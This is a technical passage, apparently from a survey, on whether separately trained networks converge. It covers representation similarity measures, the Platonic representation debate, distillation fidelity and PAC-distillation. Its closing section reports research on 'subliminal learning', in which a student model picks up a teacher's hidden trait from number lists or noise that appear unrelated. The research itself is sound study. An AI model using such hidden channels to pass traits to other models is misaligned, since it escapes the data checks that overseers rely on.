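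The difficulty is that the real scores differ from the formula. A proof that uses little computation has to assume that all the small, patternless errors in the weights add up in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error could easily exceed 1.2 even if the true error stays well below that, and then the proof fails although the network is right.

Gross and colleagues ran into this obstacle in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), when they tested the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Checking every input soon takes a lot of computation, because four numbers between 0 and 63 already allow 16.8 million inputs. They found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. But patternless errors compounded from one step to the next,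 so they suggested settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

### Which frequencies will a run choose?

Researchers still have to train a network to find out which frequencies it will use. For addition modulo 113, there are 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and a different random start can lead to a different choice.

If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant leaves the addition table intact but shuffles the frequencies. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and its starting weights are equally random for all of them, so by symmetry every frequency is equally likely to be learned. It is still unknown how many frequencies survive and which combinations occur together. He et al. can predict which frequency will come to dominate a single neuron from that neuron's starting weights, but only under their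 simplifying assumptions.

For permutations, symmetry helps much less, because the irreducible representations have matrices of different sizes and there is no reason to expect each to have the same chance of being learned. Levine states the general problem precisely for a finite group and a network with one hidden layer, trained on the usual loss with Gaussian starting weights and weight decay. The representations visible in the outputs are a random subset of those available, and the problem is to calculate the probability of each subset and how it changes with the network's width and the weight decay. Any solution would have to account for the tables of learned representations that Chughtai and colleagues collected from trained networks.

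## Do separately trained networks learn the same thing?

Networks that learn modular addition can use different frequencies and still get every sum right. Suppose that for p = 7 one network uses only frequency 1 and another uses only frequency 2. On the first network's circle, the closest numbers to 3 are 2 and 4, and on the second's they are 0 and 6. The two networks give the same answers but place different numbers close together, so researchers have to test separately whether networks compute the same function and whether they represent numbers the same way.

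### Same noise, same picture

The clearest evidence that separately trained networks can learn the same function comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoising networks on face photographs. The two networks in a pair had no training photographs in common, and the training sets ranged from one image to 100,000. Each network in a pair then generated an image from the same noise.

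With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced photographs from its own set. With 1,000, the pictures still resembled training photographs but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any image in either training set. The matching faces are better evidence that the networks learned the same thing than equal test losses would be, because two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

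Networks with the same architecture could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the function they learned is the right one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues checked this on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. The networks came close, but they kept some wave-like patterns that the best denoiser would have removed.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, varied the architecture instead of the data. They trained seven diffusion models, including convolutional networks and transformers, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each pair of models, they generated images from the same 10,000 noise samples and counted how often a copy-detection program rated the two results as near copies. Even for the least similar pair, the program did so 70% of the time.

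Models trained on very few images also agreed, because they had all memorised the same photographs. Agreement between models with the same training data is therefore no evidence of generalisation unless the images they generate are also new. Convolutional networks and transformers agreed much less when Zhang and colleagues used them to fill in missing parts of a picture. The researchers suspect that this task gives the models half-finished images unlike any they were trained on.

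Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, mostly failed the same-noise test. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that those models don't capture the underlying data, but a model that does capture it could also fail. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so two GANs could produce the same range of pictures but generate each picture from different noise.

### How much do simple statistics explain?

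Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the test with two separate sets of 30,000 faces and found a surprisingly simple source for much of the agreement. They worked out what the best linear denoiser would do. It needs only the average image and the covariances between pixels, which split into independent directions of variation. If the images have variance λ along some direction and the noise has variance σ², the denoiser keeps a fraction

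λ / (λ + σ²)

of the image's deviation from the average in that direction. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% where λ = 9 and 10% where λ = 1/9. Two random halves of a large dataset have almost the same averages and covariances, so their linear denoisers turn the same noise into almost the same picture. That picture also resembles what the trained networks produce.

When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the averages or variances differed, the trained networks agreed much less. Matching statistics therefore seem necessary, but they don't fully explain the agreement. Pictures closer to the linear prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24), and a linear denoiser can't produce the patch mosaics that Kamb and Ganguli predicted.

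The linear theory also predicts that, at each noise level, two networks will differ most along directions whose variance roughly matches the noise. When little noise is left, those directions are fine details. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports a related failure in real networks. Two denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced similar images when they started from heavy noise, but diverged when they started from lightly noised images. The networks agreed on the broad structure of a face much more than on its details, so any single measure of their agreement would depend on how much noise the testers used.

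Many diffusion models start from noise and also add fresh noise at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) took the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained and varied this injected noise separately from the starting noise. Pictures made with the same injected noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.02 when the injected noise differed. The starting noise hardly mattered. This is consistent with the original result, because the injected noise is part of the input, and a function can give different outputs for different inputs.

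In their other experiment, two networks trained on only 500 butterfly photographs each, with no overlap, also produced similar pictures when they shared the injected noise. Butterfly photographs may be unusually uniform, and training may have stopped before the networks memorised them. Even so, we can't conclude from similar pictures alone that the training sets were large enough for the networks to converge on one function.

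### Three ways to compare representations

To compare representations, researchers give two networks the same inputs and record the activations at a layer of each. The layers may have different widths, and their individual units may not correspond, so most measures compare how the inputs relate to one another in each network's activations.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts with a table K for each network. After subtracting the network's average activations, the researcher fills in the table with the inner product of every pair of inputs' representations. Then

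CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means that the two sets of representations have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the order of distances between inputs. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest inputs in each network, and the score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share.

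Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer, usually linear. If the combined network still performs well, this layer can convert the first network's representation into one that the second network can use.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a layer has a single unit, and six inputs produce the activations below. The scores compare each network with the original, using one nearest neighbour.

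| Network | Activations for inputs 1 to 6 | Shared neighbours | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 4, 10, 14, 20, 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs reordered | 0, 4, 20, 24, 10, 14 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Points shifted | 0, 6, 10, 16, 20, 26 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Reordering the pairs keeps each input's nearest neighbour the same but changes the overall layout. Small shifts barely change the layout but give four of the six inputs a new nearest neighbour. A linear stitching layer could convert the original activations into the shifted ones with small errors, but not into the reordered ones. With several units, stretching the activations a hundredfold in one direction can change both CKA and the nearest neighbours, but a linear stitching layer can undo the stretch exactly.

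For the two modular addition networks, CKA is exactly zero, and so is the overlap between their two nearest neighbours.

### From Plato to Aristotle

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their training objectives and kinds of data differ. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. In better language models, a caption's nearest neighbours more often matched those of its image in the vision models.

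Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher by chance. When the score is based on each input's k nearest neighbours among n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for any model, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 images. For CKA, the chance level rises with the width of the layer. If the activations were independent random numbers, with d per input in both networks, CKA would average about d/(d + n). In Gröger and colleagues' comparisons, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, which gives chance levels from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations are far from independent, which lowers these figures, but larger models can still score higher by chance.

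Greater depth also raises the similarity score that two models can get by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be well above their average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the best match over all layers. Repeating this many times gave them a threshold τ that unrelated pairings exceed at most 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score s to

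(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s fell below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

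*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenged this conclusion on the grounds that CKA differs from nearest neighbours in two ways, because it covers the whole layout and also requires numerical distances to match. To separate the two, the paper compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Agreement on these links survived the correction and grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. On this view, networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally.

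In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links in these spanning trees join an input to its nearest neighbour. The trees therefore add little evidence for global agreement.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction. The threshold τ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and in some model families this level grows faster than the real score. Among three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, the correction changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

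The nearest-neighbour trend can depend on how the activations are preprocessed. In the BLOOMZ family, changing only the preprocessing moved the trends at middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. A result that can reverse like this shouldn't yet count as a law about networks, although several groups have found it under the original preprocessing.

### Does the task force a representation?

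Huh and colleagues argued that networks converge partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned a version of this idea into theorems. They call layers from two networks weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from their order and scale.

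Their main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, they are strongly aligned at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. The reason is that a ReLU unit's output has a crease where the unit switches on, and no linear map applied after the ReLU can move that crease. Suppose one network's units switch at z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while another's switch at z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ − z₂ = 0. A linear map converts between the two pairs of values before the ReLU, but the creases run in different directions, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned.

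A unit counts as used if the data fall on both sides of its switching point and the next layer reads its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by the smallest number of used units that any network of the given architecture needs at that layer. Under the theorem's conditions,

share of matched units ≥ units the task needs / units in the layer.

If a task needs 80 units, the guarantee is 80% for a layer of 100 units but only 8% for a layer of 1,000. The theory therefore concerns minimal networks, although practical networks are usually much larger than their tasks require. Further theorems show that in minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through every earlier layer. There are also approximate versions, since real networks never align perfectly.

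The theory is consistent with the earlier counterexamples to identifiability. Ramakrishnan's pair of ReLU networks counts as strongly aligned because the definition allows a negative scale. The two modular addition networks fall outside it because they agree on the best answer but not on the other scores, so no linear map connects their final layers.

When a network isn't minimal, its function constrains its representation much less. Theiss and colleagues showed that extra neurons can change the representation without changing the function. They also built networks that compute different functions but have very similar representations. These constructions don't show what training usually produces, but when the team trained ReLU networks with only two hidden neurons on XOR, gradient descent found six solutions in two families, and the representations in one family were nearly unrelated to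 those in the other.

Minimality also matters when two networks learn slightly different functions, as they normally will. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied this for transducers, which are machines that take in actions, update a hidden state and produce outputs at random. Cifuentes found behaviours that different ordinary transducers can produce without having even approximately the same internal structure. But if the states are vectors and the updates are linear, all minimal machines whose behaviour lies within a small distance ε of a given behaviour map onto the same machine, with an error proportional to ε.

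That result requires the behaviour to have a finite-dimensional description. To apply it to neural networks, we must also assume that their hidden layers contain such machines. Experimenters have found some evidence for a related kind of machine, in which the last state, action and output determine the next state, but nobody has yet found the linear kind in a modern model.

### What the data and the training contribute

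Convergence might come from the data instead of the difficulty of the task. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, assume that every object has a short list of attributes and that all networks represent the same list. In their model,

representation = sum of (strength × direction) over the object's attributes + error.

The strengths and directions can differ between networks. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the strengths are comparable, and the errors are small, then two objects are close whenever they share enough attributes. A canary is therefore closer to an eagle than to an oak in every network, although the distances depend on how strongly each network represents "animal" or "flies". This would explain why objects have the same neighbours in different networks but not the same distances.

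The model also predicts that networks should agree more about familiar things. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The pattern suggested an error proportional to 1/√frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. They also extracted attributes with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a few active features. These features often matched better between models than the original activations did. But sparse autoencoders find partly different features from different random starts, so they are an imperfect way to identify a universal list of attributes.

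Another proposed reason why wider networks score higher on CKA is that more dimensions leave room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between attributes. If this explanation is right, some of the effect of width is real similarity and not a statistical accident.

Shi and colleagues attempt a general theory that would cover all these hypotheses. They rank tests of similarity by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Networks that match on all distances also match on the order of those distances, and networks that match on the order also match on neighbours. They argue that studies of the same models reached conflicting conclusions because they used tests of different strength. They also argue that the training procedure and objective help determine which tests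 separately trained networks will pass.

This has been proved in two simple models. One is a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E by VE and W by WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, doesn't change the output, and plain gradient descent keeps the part of V that affects distances close to its value at the random start. In experiments without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs passed a strict CKA test, however much data they had. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

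The other is an idealised contrastive model, in which networks learn to give related inputs similar representations. With enough data, training on two different objectives puts the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs and training that reaches the exact minimum. Even under these assumptions, matching the order for only eight test inputs took about 17 billion examples. Among real networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs with different objectives differed even in which inputs were neighbours. The theory helps clarify what the tests measure, but it can't yet predict which tests trained networks will pass.

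### One description for many networks

If separately trained networks converged, theorists could describe one and reuse the description for the others. How much they could reuse depends on what the networks share. With strong alignment, they could transfer the description unit by unit, and with weak alignment, through a linear map. Much less would transfer if the networks shared only neighbours. For example, the reordered network in the table has exactly the same neighbours as the original, but a later layer that works on one would generally fail on the other, even after a linear conversion.

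Similar representations can also come from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't remove this similarity, because untrained networks can also turn similar texts into similar activations. The trained models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so a shared representation of a problem needn't lead to the same solution.

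Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the overlap between the nearest neighbours in vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of images if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 pairs of models, using ten neighbours, and found a median of 9.1% with 256 images and 0.85% with 16,384. Part of the fall is inevitable because the ten nearest images are much closer together in a larger set, which makes the test stricter. The smaller figure is still about 14 times what chance would give, but it means that, for the median pair, more than 99% of the nearest images in one model are not among the ten nearest in the other.

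## Can a learned function be copied without being understood?

Networks trained separately may compute different functions, but engineers can train one network to imitate another. They usually do this to replace a large model with one that costs less to run, and they don't need to know how the large model works. The copies often perform well, but they may still compute a different function from the original.

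### Training on probabilities

The standard method of copying is distillation. An image classifier gives each class i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all classes and T, the temperature, is normally 1. In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) assigns these probabilities to each image, and a second model (the student) learns to reproduce them. The student's loss is −Σ p_i log q_i, where p_i are the teacher's probabilities and q_i the student's. It is lowest when the two lists match.

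Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for truck. With T = 1, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0008. An ordinary label would be just "cat", but the student can also learn from these probabilities that this cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a truck. With T = 4, the probabilities become 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, so the unlikely classes have more influence on the student's training.

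Bucilă and colleagues used a similar idea in 2006 to compress thousands of simple models into one network, and Hinton and colleagues popularized distillation in 2015.

### Accurate students and faithful copies

A student's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the teacher. If two models are each right on 70% of images, they could agree on every image or on as few as 40% of them. High agreement also doesn't prove that one model copied the other. A model that is right on 75% of images and one that is right on 95% must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs.

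Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity when the student had the same architecture as the teacher. A perfect copy was possible because the student could have learned the teacher's exact weights. A small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. But a 56-layer network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, stayed below 80% agreement, even with extra synthetic training images.

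When the teacher was a group of five such networks, students trained with the best method reached 86% agreement with it. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the group nearly as much, so most of the agreement probably came from student and teacher both being good at the task.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, students trained on fewer images copied their teacher less faithfully but were more accurate than it was. A perfect copy can't outperform the original, so a student can outperform its teacher only by copying it imperfectly.

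Stanton and colleagues found that students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. This contributed more to low fidelity than any lack of information in those images about the teacher's function. With heavy image distortions, agreement on the training images fell to 60%. In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%.

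In a further experiment, the student started partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, training still ended at a poor match, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. Gradient descent could therefore find the copy only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights.

Later work has mostly confirmed that copies are imperfect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, although students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

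*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that knowledge counts as transferred only if the student model resembles its teacher significantly more than control models do. Even then, agreement on wrong answers may grow more than agreement on right ones, so the student could learn the teacher's mistakes more readily than its skills. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost, because it can score well on tests despite the loss.

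### When the copier can use the weights

Ordinary distillation uses only the teacher's outputs. Boix-Adserà asked how much easier copying becomes when an algorithm can also use the teacher's weights, and defined PAC-distillation to study this. The name comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard theory of learning from examples.

| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
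| The algorithm receives | Random inputs and their correct labels | Random inputs and the source model f, including its weights |
| The algorithm doesn't know | The function f and the input distribution D | The input distribution D |
| The algorithm must produce | A model g from a chosen class that rarely disagrees with f | The same |

In both cases, the probability that g disagrees with f on a new input must be at most ε, and the algorithm may fail to find such a g with probability at most δ. Distillation is never the harder problem, because anyone who has f can compute the labels. It is trivial if g may be the same kind of model as f, since the algorithm can return f itself. It is interesting when g must be a different kind of model, such as a small decision tree.

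Boix-Adserà proved that if it is possible to translate every source model to any desired accuracy, then

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

random inputs are enough, rounded up to a whole number. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, and it stays the same even if no finite number of labelled examples would be enough to learn g from scratch.

To prove this, we put all possible inputs in a list. Since translation to any accuracy is possible, for every N there is an allowed model g_N that agrees with f exactly on the first N inputs. We draw 300 random inputs, let N be the position of the one furthest down the list, and output g_N. Its error can exceed 1% only if the inputs beyond position N have a total probability of more than 1% and all 300 draws missed them. The chance of that is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

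This argument shows that g_N exists but gives no efficient way to find it. It also relies on a strong assumption. When the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for images of a fixed size on a computer, translation to arbitrary accuracy requires an allowed model that matches f on every input. The algorithm then needs no random inputs. In practice, people usually want the best small tree available, even if none matches f exactly. Boix-Adserà calls this agnostic distillation and constructs cases in which the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

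### Turning a network into a decision tree

Boix-Adserà gives an efficient algorithm for one kind of translation, under an assumption about the network's activations. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, with each result determining the next test, and then outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a network has learned to compute such a tree from 100 input bits. Every path from the top of the tree to a lower point corresponds to a statement such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0".

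Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's hidden activations for input x. The network has the linear representation property for a collection of functions if, for each function h in the collection, there is a fixed list of weights w, of length at most τ, such that

w · φ(x) = h(x) for every input x.

Here the collection consists of the statements for all the routes, and h(x) is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. The limit on the length of w excludes information so faint that only enormous weights could recover it. Researchers have found many features in trained networks that roughly fit this description, but a particular network may not represent the statements this algorithm needs.

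The algorithm has two phases:

1. **Search.** It starts with the 200 statements about a single bit. For each one, it fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the statement is true, and keeps the statements for which this works well. It adds one more bit to each survivor in every possible way, tests the new statements, and continues to the depth of the tree.
2. **Assembly.** It estimates how strongly the network favours 1 over 0 when each surviving statement is true. It then puts together the tree that agrees with the network most often, building the best large trees out of the best small ones.

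The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of these statements with short w. If the inputs are uniformly random, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of bits and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. An algorithm that could run the network but not read its activations would face an NP-hard problem in general, so a fast one is unlikely to exist.

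Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random trees. For five trees of depth 5, keeping the best 1,000 statements at each stage produced four trees that were right on essentially every input and one that was right on 97%. This took about 540,000 tests, while a full search would have covered roughly 2.5 billion statements. Keeping only 10 statements per stage reduced accuracy to between 69% and 81%.

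People can read the resulting tree, so it also describes the function it copies. But Boix-Adserà already knew that these networks had learned trees. Someone with an unfamiliar network would have to guess what kind of model to look for.

In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extended the method to problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. One such problem is whether a path of at most two links connects point 1 to point n. A simple procedure solves it: it marks point 1, marks every neighbour of a marked point, repeats that step once, and checks whether point n is marked. A graph neural network suits this procedure because it applies the same rule at every point in each round. A single decision tree for the whole problem would grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

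Le and Weber assume that the rule is a small decision tree and that, for each route through that tree, the source network linearly represents the result of running the whole procedure with that route as the rule. They prove that a modest number of samples then suffices. However, their bound on the running time is a polynomial in 2^(nrl) and other quantities, where n is the number of points, r the depth of the tree and l the number of rounds. With 10 points, a depth of 3 and two rounds, 2^(nrl) is about 10¹⁸. They acknowledge that the method isn't practical for large graphs.

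### Replacing a network one part at a time

Engineers can also copy a network's internal activations layer by layer, which lets them change its architecture. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replaced the layers of a "guide" network with layers of a different kind, starting at the input. They trained each new layer, together with all earlier replacements, until its activations resembled the guide's according to a similarity measure such as CKA. After replacing every layer, they trained the new network on the original task.

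The table shows the results with CKA. The first three rows give accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The last two give perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives results for networks of the new kind trained directly on the task for the same number of steps.

| Conversion | Original network | Converted from trained guide | Converted from untrained guide | Trained directly |
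|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional ResNet-18 to fully connected network | 69.7% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| DINOv2 to a version without attention | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to the shallower ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 to a version with recurrent layers instead of attention | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 |

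In the first conversion, freezing each new layer before adding the next reduced accuracy from 62% to 31%, because errors in the early layers built up.

The untrained guides had random weights, yet they produced 94% of the improvement over direct training in the first conversion. Most of the fully connected network's gain must therefore have come from the guide's convolutional architecture. In the conversion from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, the guide's training mattered more, accounting for nearly half of the improvement.

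These figures also measure the converted network's accuracy, not how closely it matches the guide. The final stage trains the converted network on correct answers, which does not reward it for keeping the guide's mistakes. The experiment shows that one architecture can help another learn a task, but it is weak evidence that the second network has copied the first one's function.

### Copying as a test of a hypothesis

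If researchers suspect that a network has a certain structure, they can distil it into a model built with that structure and measure how well the copy fits. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) used this method to test the hypothesis that the feedforward layers of standard language models already behave approximately like mixtures of experts. These layers sit between the attention layers, and all their neurons take part in processing every token. Some newer models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few small subnetworks for each token.

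This is plausible if each input to the layer combines only a few directions out of a large fixed set. Suppose the input is always one of d perpendicular directions, and the layer only has to pass it on unchanged. An ordinary layer needs d neurons and runs all of them on every input, while a mixture of experts can have one neuron per direction and run only the one that matches the input. Boix-Adsera also proved that this saving disappears for Gaussian inputs, which have no such structure. Passing them on with even moderate accuracy takes at least d/2 active neurons, unless the number of expert combinations is exponentially large.

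To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera took the middle feedforward layer from each of three small language models, with 70 to 410 million weights, and trained students to copy it using about 4 million inputs derived from Wikipedia text. The students were either smaller ordinary layers or mixtures with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts. In some cases, the mixture matched the ordinary student's performance with one eighth as many active neurons. The mixtures had almost no advantage when the real inputs were replaced with Gaussian noise that had the same averages and covariances.

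The Gaussian control shows that mixtures aren't just better students, which makes the result convincing evidence of structure in these layers. However, a mixture that uses few neurons at a time still contains thousands of them, and the experiment doesn't reveal what any of them does. A good fit supports the hypothesis, but a poor fit could just mean that training failed, as it did for Stanton and colleagues. In Boix-Adsera's own experiments, a more restricted router generally gave better copies, although the unrestricted router could have represented the same functions.

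### Learning from unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that appear unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the model, the student, on them. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and it depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

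Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a simple digit classifier, where it is easier to analyse. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher is trained only to classify digits, but this also changes its extra outputs because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times. On average, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had never trained on a digit or a label.

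Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. Suppose that the teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ. Let J be the table of how much each extra output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's extra outputs then change by JΔ. A student at the same starting point sees this difference, and one step of gradient descent to reduce it moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Comparing this direction with the teacher's step gives

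Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The teacher's step lowered its loss on digits, so if the steps are small, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For example, take two weights, a teacher step Δ = (3, 1) and one extra output with J = (1, 2). The output changes by 3 + 2 = 5, so the student moves in the direction 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). This direction is quite different from (3, 1), but the angle between them is only 45 degrees.

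If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. The extra outputs then don't reliably guide the student, because they depend on the teacher's starting weights. The students in Stanton and colleagues' experiments were instead trained on the teacher's probabilities for real classes, which are informative from any starting point. This may explain why giving students their teacher's initial weights had no benefit (77.1% agreement, against 77.2% without).

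Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a relative of the neural tangent kernel to trace the effect of the extra outputs through the shared hidden layers to the digit outputs. Their formula predicts that adding extra outputs increases transmission, because a few outputs can reflect only a few directions of change in the hidden layers. It also suggests why noise works better than real images, since noise activates the hidden layers in every direction.

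The theorem covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee student and teacher stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the alignment throughout training. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed in a direction that improved digit classification, though the average alignment was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075). When they removed this component from each update, the students matched the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem also operates over a full training run.

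In language models, the effect is more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models whose weights are public. Researchers usually train the students with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a restricted correction to them. The lower a setting called the rank, the more restricted the correction. One model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the model without the opening instructions it had seen in training.

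The digit effect and the language-model effect may have different causes. LoRA can't explain the digit result, because those students trained without it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Nief and colleagues' experiments, because a prompt gave the teachers their preferences and the teachers' weights never changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to a fixed vector that the student learns to add to its activations. In the digit network, the corresponding change is to train only the added constants, and this left accuracy close to 10%.

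A fixed vector may not be the whole explanation for language models either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student trained on unrelated data improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best added vector reached only 48.8%. Students also learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, and none of the written instructions tested gave the original model the same ability. A random network's function has no obvious description in words, so one model passed on a function that nobody had described, through data in which a reader would find no trace of it.

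## Can a network be rebuilt from a description of what it learned?

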